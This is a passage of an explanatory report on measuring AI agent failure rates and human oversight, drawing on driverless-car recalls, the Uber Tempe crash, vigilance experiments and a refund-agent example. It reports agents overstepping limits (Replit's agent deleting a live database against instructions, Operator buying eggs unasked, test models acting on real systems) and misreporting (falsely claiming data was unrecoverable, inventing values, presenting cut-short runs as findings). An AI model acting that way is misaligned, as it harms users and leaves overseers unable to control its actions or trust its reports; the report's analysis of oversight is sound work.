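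The 0.4% covers only kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet, so it remains even if the shop fixes all 60 known kinds perfectly. The agent's failures would drop from 20 a day to about four, all of kinds new to the shop. Fixing the 40 rare kinds contributes little to that drop. By the same reasoning, their combined future frequency is about twice the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice, divided by the number of cases. If there were ten such kinds, that would be 0.2%, or two failures a day, and the margin of error on the 0.4% would be about 0.15 percentage points either way.

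Alan Turing developed the idea with I. J. Good while breaking German codes, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing. Böhme tested six open-source programs with automatically generated inputs for a total of about eight months, and found that this estimate and related ones became more accurate as testing went on.

The estimate can also distinguish Koopman's two cars. In the first car's test, almost no kind of surprise appears just once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second car's test, about 990 kinds appear just once, so the estimate is 0.99 new surprises per million miles, and developers can tell in advance that the fixes will hardly help. An agent's owner can therefore measure whether the agent has a heavy tail.

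*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same estimate for deciding when to release software, because it errs on the high side on average. A single estimate can still be too low. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects and 25 user reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time. The paper also divides by the number of defects users encounter, not by the number of cases. For the shop, that gives 40 / 200, or a 20% chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind.

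The estimate assumes that future cases will resemble the 10,000 that the shop graded. Christmas, a new product range, a new version of the agent or a fraudster who learns what works could each change the mix. The estimate also assumes that cases are independent. If one gang sends the same false claim 12 times, a kind of failure that should count once is counted 12 times, and the estimate comes out too low. Böhme adds that the estimate covers only failures that the checker can detect. It would miss a leak of a customer's address that nobody noticed.

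The shop also has to decide which failures count as the same kind. The estimate would be 2% if the shop treated every failure as unique, and zero if it treated all wrong refunds as one kind. A sensible rule is that two failures are of the same kind if one fix would prevent both. Even with a good rule, the estimate doesn't measure severity, so the next new failure might cost the shop $150 or $50,000.

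### What surprised the makers of driverless cars

When a manufacturer recalls vehicles in the United States, it has to describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driverless cars, these filings are among the best public accounts of failures that the designers didn't expect.

| Recall | What the cars could do | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | Pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still | 950 |
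| Waymo, December 2025 | Pass a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop | 3,791 |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Drive at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| Waymo, November 2026 (two recalls) | Enter closed freeway lanes, or move off when police had signaled them to stop | 4,488 |

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do, but nobody had foreseen that the car might do it with a person underneath. Cruise estimated that without a fix, a similar serious crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For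 a fleet driving a million miles a month, that is one every ten months to eight years.

School buses are far more common, and the failure involving them had a different cause. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes implied that a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case occurred on 22 September, about a week after the software reached most of the fleet, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. The feature hadn't caused this problem before the update, so the failure came from the combination of the two, which is easy to miss when engineers test one change at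 a time.

Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. On 12 January 2026, one did so in Austin after its software had asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. Koopman's *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) attributes this incident to the remote worker and notes that three human drivers also passed the bus. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. The cars were evidently passing school buses because of more than one kind of failure.

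Construction zones followed the same pattern. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that a ramp was closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that either prioritized avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. Waymo updated the software in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for one of the two new recalls.

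On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The designers had prepared for water but not for how the car should respond on a road with that speed limit. That same day, Waymo stopped sending cars to places with a high risk of flooding.

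The failure during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 is the hardest of these to find by testing one car. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. That worked for an occasional broken light, but when the lights failed across much of the city, the requests arrived together and the replies came late. The refund agent could fail in the same way if a courier's website went down and the agent sent 600 cases to one clerk in a morning.

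NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* described the injuries as minor. Until the investigation is complete, the crash shouldn't count as evidence of an unforeseen fault.

Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that many of the situations that trouble robotaxis, such as encounters with school buses, are too common to count as edge cases. Koopman avoids this objection by defining an edge case as anything that the training data doesn't cover well enough. By his definition, any mistake by a car without an equipment fault shows that it met an edge case, so no such mistake can count against the theory that edge cases cause them. The recall reports are more informative because they describe faults in how the software ranked its priorities and how its parts worked together. More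 miles of driving before release would not necessarily have revealed these faults.

Nearly all these faults were present in the whole fleet. In each of its three filings from December 2025 to July 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A careless human driver endangers only the people around one car, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. This is why five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Similarly, if a courier changed the format of its delivery records overnight, the refund agent could misread the records for all of that courier's parcels by lunchtime. Adding a second agent to check the first may not help much, because Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

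### Why agents fail unexpectedly

There is no equivalent of the recall filings for agent failures, and the two best-known cases of 2025 became public because the people affected wrote about them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Every customer whose agent could reach a live database faced the same risk, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

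Earlier that year, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, although OpenAI had designed it to ask first. One purchase doesn't show how often that safeguard failed for other users.

In 2026, models being tested at several organizations acted on real systems outside their test environments. Broadly, the models misjudged whether their surroundings were real. Pan and colleagues treat these cases as failures of containment and oversight as well as of the models, since the test environments should have prevented any outside effect.

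These incidents have different causes, and most have more than one. Sometimes the instructions leave out a limit that a person would take for granted. Fowler asked for cheap eggs and presumably saw no need to say he wasn't ready to buy them. The refund shop might tell its agent to resolve complaints quickly without adding that it mustn't promise vouchers. Writing down more limits helps, but Lemkin had stated his limit and the agent could still ignore it. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits with permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

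An agent may also act sensibly on a false belief about its surroundings, as the models under test did. That belief can come from outside the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. None of the three appears to have failed when examined alone. At the shop, the agent could read a cached delivery record and refuse a refund for a parcel that the courier has since reported lost.

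Some agents fail by taking a shortcut towards the goal, like the one that invented values when it couldn't reproduce a published result. If the shop rewards its agent for settling claims quickly, the agent could learn to approve every small claim without reading the delivery record.

The same agent also failed to report an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra did the same in Epoch AI's test when it presented its own cut-short runs as a finding. Unreported obstacles are one of the easier problems to look for. The shop can block access to the delivery record in a few hundred test cases and check whether the agent mentions that it couldn't read the record.

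A mistake becomes a loss when nobody can undo it, so restricting tools with irreversible effects is useful even against failures that nobody has foreseen. The shop could hold each payment for an hour before sending it, or cap the agent's total daily payments. Koopman recommends a similar design for vehicles, in which a simple, carefully tested program stops the complicated one whenever it leaves a region known to be safe, whatever the cause of the fault. But this kind of check can't stop a harmful action inside the permitted region, such as a wrong refund of $40.

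### Ways to search, and what each one misses

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately break something and watch what the system does. Koopman's colleagues fed robots a mixture of normal and absurd inputs while a monitor checked whether they broke any safety rule. Infinite numbers, clocks that ran backwards and out-of-date data all caused trouble, and one command containing an infinite angle made a robot's joint spin dangerously. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest injecting tool errors, corrupted memory, misleading web pages and mid-task crashes.

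Fault injection finds severe failures quickly because testers don't have to wait for rare conditions to arise. But they have to choose which faults to inject, and many of the incidents above involved no fault. All the parts of a Waymo car could have been working when it drove past a school bus. Similarly, agents in the Princeton tests coped well with broken tools but less well with customers who worded a request differently. Fault injection also doesn't measure how often a tool will fail, only what happens if it does.

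Simulation can cover far more ground than road driving. Waymo says it has simulated tens of billions of miles, and it considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road. A simulator in which other drivers react can also produce situations that nobody wrote down, because ordinary elements can combine in new ways. In a test of an AI agent, a simulated refund customer might change the delivery address, then ask about a second order, and expose a fault that neither request would reveal alone. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation, like driving on a closed course, tests only what someone has thought of. That is too strong for simulators like these, but their designers still choose the elements. A simulator without power failures won't show that one can cause a shortage of remote workers.

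Random simulation can also use nearly all its runs on safe cases and produce too few failures to estimate their frequency, according to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* by DNV, a company that certifies safety. Testers can instead concentrate on cases near the limit of what the system handles and weight the results by how often such cases occur in reality. If one order in 1,000 is a split payment, the shop could simulate 1,000 split payments. If 50 failed, then with 1,000 orders a day, split payments would cause about 0.05 failures a day in normal operation. The method works only for kinds of cases that the testers already suspect.

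Logs of near misses come from real customers, so they can include situations that no designer imagined. Waymo found the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring, without a police citation. Most of the freeway incidents in its filings were near misses too.

A log contains only what someone decided to record, and it can't reveal a failure until the agent is already dealing with customers. Some failures also give no warning: an agent might send one customer's whole file to another without any earlier near miss to log. Even when the log contains the evidence, Pan and colleagues report that it is still difficult to work out the type and location of a fault from an agent's records.

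Incident databases let a company learn from other people's failures. After the Replit case, anyone running an agent could check whether it was able to delete live data. However, the entries are mostly incidents that attracted attention, and they rarely include how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Pan and colleagues use the databases to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates. To show why, they use California's records of 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars left autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile.

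Since each method misses different failures, the overlap between two methods gives a rough estimate of how many kinds both have missed. Suppose the shop finds 30 kinds of failure in the refund agent through simulation and 20 in the near-miss log, with 12 on both lists. The log then contains 40% of the kinds found in simulation. If its 20 kinds are also 40% of all kinds, there are 50 in total, and the shop has found 38 of them and missed 12. The true number missed is probably higher, because a failure that is easy to find by one method is often easy to find by the other.

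## Measuring how many errors human oversight catches

Some failures will get past every method of searching for them, which is a good reason to keep a clerk who approves the refund agent's payments. How much the clerk helps depends on the *catch rate*, the share of the agent's failures that the clerk stops before the money goes out. If the agent fails in a share *f* of cases and the catch rate is *c*, failures still reach customers in a share *f*(1 − *c*) of cases. At 95% success and a catch rate of 80%, 10 of the day's 50 failures reach customers.

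The clerk will also reject some decisions that were right. Suppose the clerk does this to 2% of them and stops 80% of the wrong ones:

| Agent's success rate | Failures a day | Stopped | Reach customers | Correct decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 |

When the agent is right 99% of the time, the clerk stops 8 bad decisions a day and rejects 20 good ones. Rejecting good decisions does little harm if a colleague gives rejected cases a second look, because the customer only waits longer. But if the clerk replaces each of those 20 good decisions with a wrong one, customers get 22 wrong decisions a day with the review and 10 without it.

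### Planting errors in the queue

The shop can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real cases. It could take 200 failures from earlier tests, change the names and dates, and mix them into the clerk's queue at five a day for 40 working days. The payment system would block payment on the planted cases, so a miss would lose the shop no money. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using X-ray machines that insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag.

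If the clerk stops 150 of the 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. With only 20 planted errors and 15 stopped, the true rate could be from about 53% to 89%. The shop also needs a separate rate for each kind of failure. A clerk who checks every sum carefully may never read the agent's message to the customer, and so would miss someone else's address in it.

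Planting errors may make the clerk more alert, because it increases the number of bad cases. If the agent makes ten real mistakes a day, five planted ones raise the number by half. An audit avoids this problem. Suppose that in a month the clerk correctly stops 240 failures, and a second person regrades a tenth of the approved cases and finds six more. That suggests the clerk missed about 60, for a catch rate of 240 / 300, or 80%. However, this estimate rests on only six cases, and the auditor can miss errors too. It makes sense to use both methods.

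Review times are easy to record and can be just as informative. A clerk who approves 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the complaint, the delivery record and the rules. If the log shows that the clerk approved a case after three seconds without opening the delivery record, the clerk didn't check it.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person gets little practice and loses the skill needed to take over. If the machine also weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, a person can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that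 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training that person.

Bainbridge drew on wartime research into *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth had asked people to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a dial in small steps, and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and just over a quarter in each half-hour after that.

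People can also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of this effect disappeared in a similar task if people could take back a hasty answer. This is a reason to delay each payment briefly so that the clerk can reverse an approval.

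People also monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works, a problem researchers call *automation complacency*. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had a constant level of reliability noticed about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose system alternated between better and worse periods. People did much better when monitoring the gauges was their only task, so a shop may catch a smaller share of errors if it gives its clerk other work between approvals.

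A related problem, *automation bias*, is the tendency to accept a machine's judgment over other evidence. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students flew a simulator with or without an aid that announced important events. Those without the aid responded to 97% of the events. Those with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, although their instruments showed every one. Experts do better, but they also show this bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. The clerk who sees the agent's decision before reading the file is in the same position as these radiologists.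 Showing the file first would probably help, but it would take longer.

These experiments explain why the catch rate may fall as the agent improves, but customers can still be better off with the improved agent. If the clerk missed errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, 16 failures a day would reach customers when the agent made 100, and 3 would when it made 10. However, a shop that measured an 84% catch rate with the first agent and assumed the same for the second would overestimate the improvement. It would expect fewer than two failures a day to reach customers, but the actual number would be three.

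### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records and a camera that faced the operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

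| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, classified as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", still outside the path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, still outside the path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified as "other", partly in the path; the car plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
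| 1.2 | Classified as a bicycle, fully in the path; the software detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators regularly encountered such pedestrians and the company trained them for it.

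Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the car brake hard for no reason. The design relied on the operator to act in an emergency but gave no warning when the delay began. The car also came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving to avoid interference between it and Uber's driving system. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman walked, and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

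The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking at the area where the phone lay for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It cited two further factors: the pedestrian crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras that could show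 whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". It also cited research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and she was not the only one to break Uber's phone policy. Uber identified 18 operators who had done so in the eleven months to February 2018, even though it mostly checked the recordings only after someone reported a problem. One could still reasonably put more of the blame on her, because streaming a show at work is a more deliberate choice than the lapses of attention in a laboratory. Uber never measured the catch rate on which its test program depended.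 After the crash, it returned to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Cars that ask for help

A driverless taxi has no driver to watch the road, so its owner relies on *remote assistance*, in which the car sends a question to a person elsewhere when its software is unsure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote workers do not monitor cars continuously and that the software can reject their advice. On 17 February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and the fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the workers were never idle, they would have less than two minutes per ride on average.

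That is only an upper limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, declined to disclose the actual number of requests. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, which runs shuttles, replied that its rate keeps changing and that the companies don't measure it in a comparable way. That is a good reason not to rank companies by their rates, but a poor reason to withhold them, since each company could publish its own definition. In 2023, Cruise's chief executive said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time.

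Companies also differ in what their remote staff can do. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, while other companies generally limit theirs to giving advice. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state rules that set qualifications and training for remote staff and require companies to report cars that get stuck. These reports may indirectly show how well remote assistance works.

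A safety driver has to notice the problem, whereas remote assistance depends on the car to notice it and on a person to then answer correctly in time. Either part can fail. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car noticed a stopped school bus, but a remote worker misled it. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. A worker in Michigan answered "No" to its question about the bus's signals, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Its software followed the dangerous advice, although all seven companies later assured the senator that their software would ignore such advice.

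The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed the other weakness of human oversight, which is that answers can come too slowly. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They handled the dark traffic lights well until their requests for human confirmation surged at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has no power, so that they ask less often.

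### Approving an agent's work

Many AI agents can ask a person for permission before each action, such as running a command or editing a file. The person's role resembles a safety driver's more than a remote assistant's, because the requests come at every step and nearly all are harmless. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests.

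That number alone doesn't prove that people approve by habit. If 5% of the requests were harmful, a user who rejected 7% might have stopped all the harmful ones or none. Finding out would require planted errors or an audit. Still, after a hundred harmless requests, a person has little reason to read the next one closely. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make agents safe. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions to block, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

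Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

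Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, while those who have switched approvals off can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if the total number of corrections fell. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who leave after ten.

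The same study looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, however, and tended to overcount human involvement. Oversight therefore seems to be least common on the work that is hardest to check. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, so a company could require a person's approval for those and let most of the others proceed.

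Some work is too large for even a willing person to review. A study of code review at Cisco found that reviewers missed more defects when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a 10,000-line change takes 25 hours to read, and an agent can write one much faster. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, compared teams with high and low AI use in 2025. The heavy users merged 98% more changes, their average change was 154% larger, and changes spent 91% longer in review. Even if reviewers spent all of that time reading, each line got about a quarter less attention. The comparison can't show that AI caused all of this, since fast-growing teams may adopt AI sooner.

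OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) comes closest to measuring how many errors human reviewers catch in AI-written code. The researchers paid people to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Qualified reviewers found about 25% of the bugs, while a model trained to criticize code found about 85%. A company's own staff may catch more than a quarter of an agent's mistakes, because the bugs in the study were deliberately hard to see and the reviewers didn't know the code as its developers would. But a company that has never tested its reviewers with planted bugs has no better estimate. The model also reported more nonexistent bugs than the reviewers did. The results suggest having a model review the code first and a person check its findings.

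### Fewer approvals, or better-aimed ones

Less frequent approval can raise the catch rate if people spend the time they save on the right cases. Suppose the shop's clerk catches 40% of failures when approving all 1,000 cases at 29 seconds each. If the clerk reviews only 200 cases, with almost two and a half minutes for each, the catch rate on those might rise to 90%. The overall rate then depends on how many of the failures are among the 200:

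| How the shop picks the 200 cases | Share of failures among them | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 18% |
| By a fairly good rule | 50% | 45% |
| By a very good rule | 70% | 63% |

Selective review beats approving everything only if the 200 cases contain more than 40 / 90, or 44%, of the failures. The agent's stated confidence may not pick those cases well enough, because some recent models were close to chance at telling likely successes from failures. The shop can also use facts that don't depend on the agent's judgment, such as a large sum, a gift card or a message that contains an address. The sample should still include a few random cases so that the shop can find out which failures the selection rule misses.

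Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent and would gain from fewer interruptions, but the experiments on vigilance support its doubt about constant approval, though not dropping approval without a replacement. Anthropic's data shows how often people approve and interrupt, but not how many errors they miss, so it can't show whether experienced users oversee their agents better than new ones. In OpenAI's research, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful longer tasks, so at least some of those interventions probably helped.

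### When requests for help can replace watching

If no one watches the agent, the catch rate is the share of would-be failures in which the agent asks for help, multiplied by the share of those requests that get a correct answer in time. For example, if an agent asks for help before 90% of its would-be failures, and 95% of those requests get a correct answer in time, the catch rate is about 86%. That would be better than most of the human monitors in the experiments, but it depends almost entirely on the agent recognizing when it needs help.

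There is some evidence of that ability. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. An agent could ask about every hard task and every trivial preference and still miss its own mistakes.

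The shop can test this with two sets of cases it already has, one that the agent got wrong in earlier trials and one of ordinary cases. It can run both through the agent several times and count how often the agent refers cases from each set to a clerk. If the agent refers most of the first set and few of the second, that would justify moving the clerk from approving payments to answering the agent's questions. The shop should then plant errors in those questions too, because a clerk who almost always agrees with the agent's suggestion may answer as carelessly as the worker in Michigan seems to have done. It also needs enough clerks for days when the agent refers unusually many cases.

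Waiting for an answer must also be safe. Aurora says that if nobody replies to one of its trucks, the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. The refund agent can leave the money unpaid. An agent halfway through moving a database may not be able to stop safely, so it should ask before it starts.

An agent can't ask for help with a mistake it doesn't recognize, even if it would get a good answer. If it attaches the wrong customer's file to a reply, it will most likely send the reply without asking. To catch that kind of mistake, the shop needs a separate check on every outgoing message, or a clerk who still reads them.

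## Setting the failure rate that permits autonomy

Once an agent makes few enough mistakes, paying a clerk to check every case costs more than the mistakes the clerk would prevent. The failure rate at which this happens depends on how much harm each mistake does, so no single reliability target can fit every agent, or even every kind of mistake that one agent makes.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on a case, *L* the average loss from a failure, *d* the catch rate and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, the shop loses *pL* per case on average. With review, it pays *c* for every case and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* to the failures that the clerk misses. Review therefore saves *pdL* and costs *c*, so it costs more than it saves when

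*p* < *c* / (*dL*).

Suppose each review costs the refund shop $2 (four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour) and the clerk catches 70% of failures.

| Failure | Loss | Threshold | In 1,000 cases a day | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | $150 | 2 / (0.7 × 150) = 1.9% | 19 a day | 1.7 |
| Data exposure | $50,000 | 2 / (0.7 × 50,000) = 0.0057% | one every 17 or 18 days | 4.2 |

The same review can catch both kinds of failure, so the shop has to add the savings together. An agent that pays a wrong refund in 1% of cases and exposes data in one case in 30,000 is below both thresholds. But reviewing its work saves 0.7 × ($1.50 + $1.67), or $2.22 a case, which is more than the $2 the review costs.

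Reviews also delay payments, and clerks sometimes reject correct decisions. If *w* is the cost of the delay per case, *r* the share of correct decisions that the clerk rejects and *k* the cost of each such rejection, the threshold becomes (*c* + *w* + *rk*) / (*dL* + *rk*). If the delay costs 50 cents, the clerk rejects 2% of correct decisions and a colleague rechecks each of these for $10, the thresholds rise to 2.6% for wrong refunds and 0.0077% for data exposures. If the clerk instead turns each wrongly rejected decision into a wrong refund, *k* is $150 and the threshold for wrong refunds rises to 5.1%.

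A poor reviewer raises the threshold too. If the clerk caught only 10% of wrong refunds, the basic formula would give a threshold of 13%. Below that rate, the review costs more than it saves. But an agent that makes 130 wrong refunds a day would cost the shop almost $20,000 a day, and the shop might do better to have clerks settle the cases themselves. The cost rule only compares the agent with and without a particular review, so it can't show whether the shop should use the agent at all.

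### Losses that an average hides

A few very large losses can dominate an average. If one data exposure in 1,000 leaks the whole customer database, at a cost of $50 million, that adds $50,000 to the average loss, which doubles the average and halves the threshold. The shop can't check this rate against its own records, because at one exposure every 17 or 18 days it would need about 48 years to see 1,000 of them. If losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, with no upper limit, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the average, so there is no finite average to put into the formula. The shop can make the average usable again by limiting what the agent can reach, for example to one customer's file at a time.

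The cost rule also assumes that the shop will survive long enough for its losses to average out. Suppose a kind of failure that would close the shop, which is worth $5 million, happens once in 2 million cases. That is rarer than the threshold of one in 1.75 million, so under the cost rule the shop should drop the review, which would cost $730,000 a year and save about $640,000 on average. But the shop's chance of closing each year is 17% without the review and 5% with it, and most owners would pay the extra $90,000 to reduce that risk. A large company could treat the same loss as an ordinary expense. No company can treat a death or the loss of an archive's only copy that way, because money can't replace either.

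Finally, a company usually counts only the losses it has to cover. If most victims of a data exposure never traced it to the shop, an exposure might cost the shop $5,000 instead of $50,000. The threshold would be ten times higher, even though each exposure would harm customers just as much.

Adding the customers' losses to *L* helps, but the total still doesn't show who bears the harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote another researcher's example of a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The car saves 900 lives overall, but the public may still reject it. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children hit in school crosswalks by speeding robotaxis. He concludes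 that a car should meet several minimum requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and that good results on one can't make up for failing another.

Each added requirement could delay a system that would do good overall. Koopman limits this problem by setting most of his requirements at the level of a reasonably good human rather than perfection. The refund shop could do something similar. A separate limit for customers who write poor English would expose an agent that made fewer mistakes in total but refused many more of these customers' valid claims.

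### As good as the average human

A company can compare an agent's mistakes with those of the people who do the job now. Engineers say that a self-driving car has a *positive risk balance* if it is safer than a human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as a common but not universally accepted criterion.

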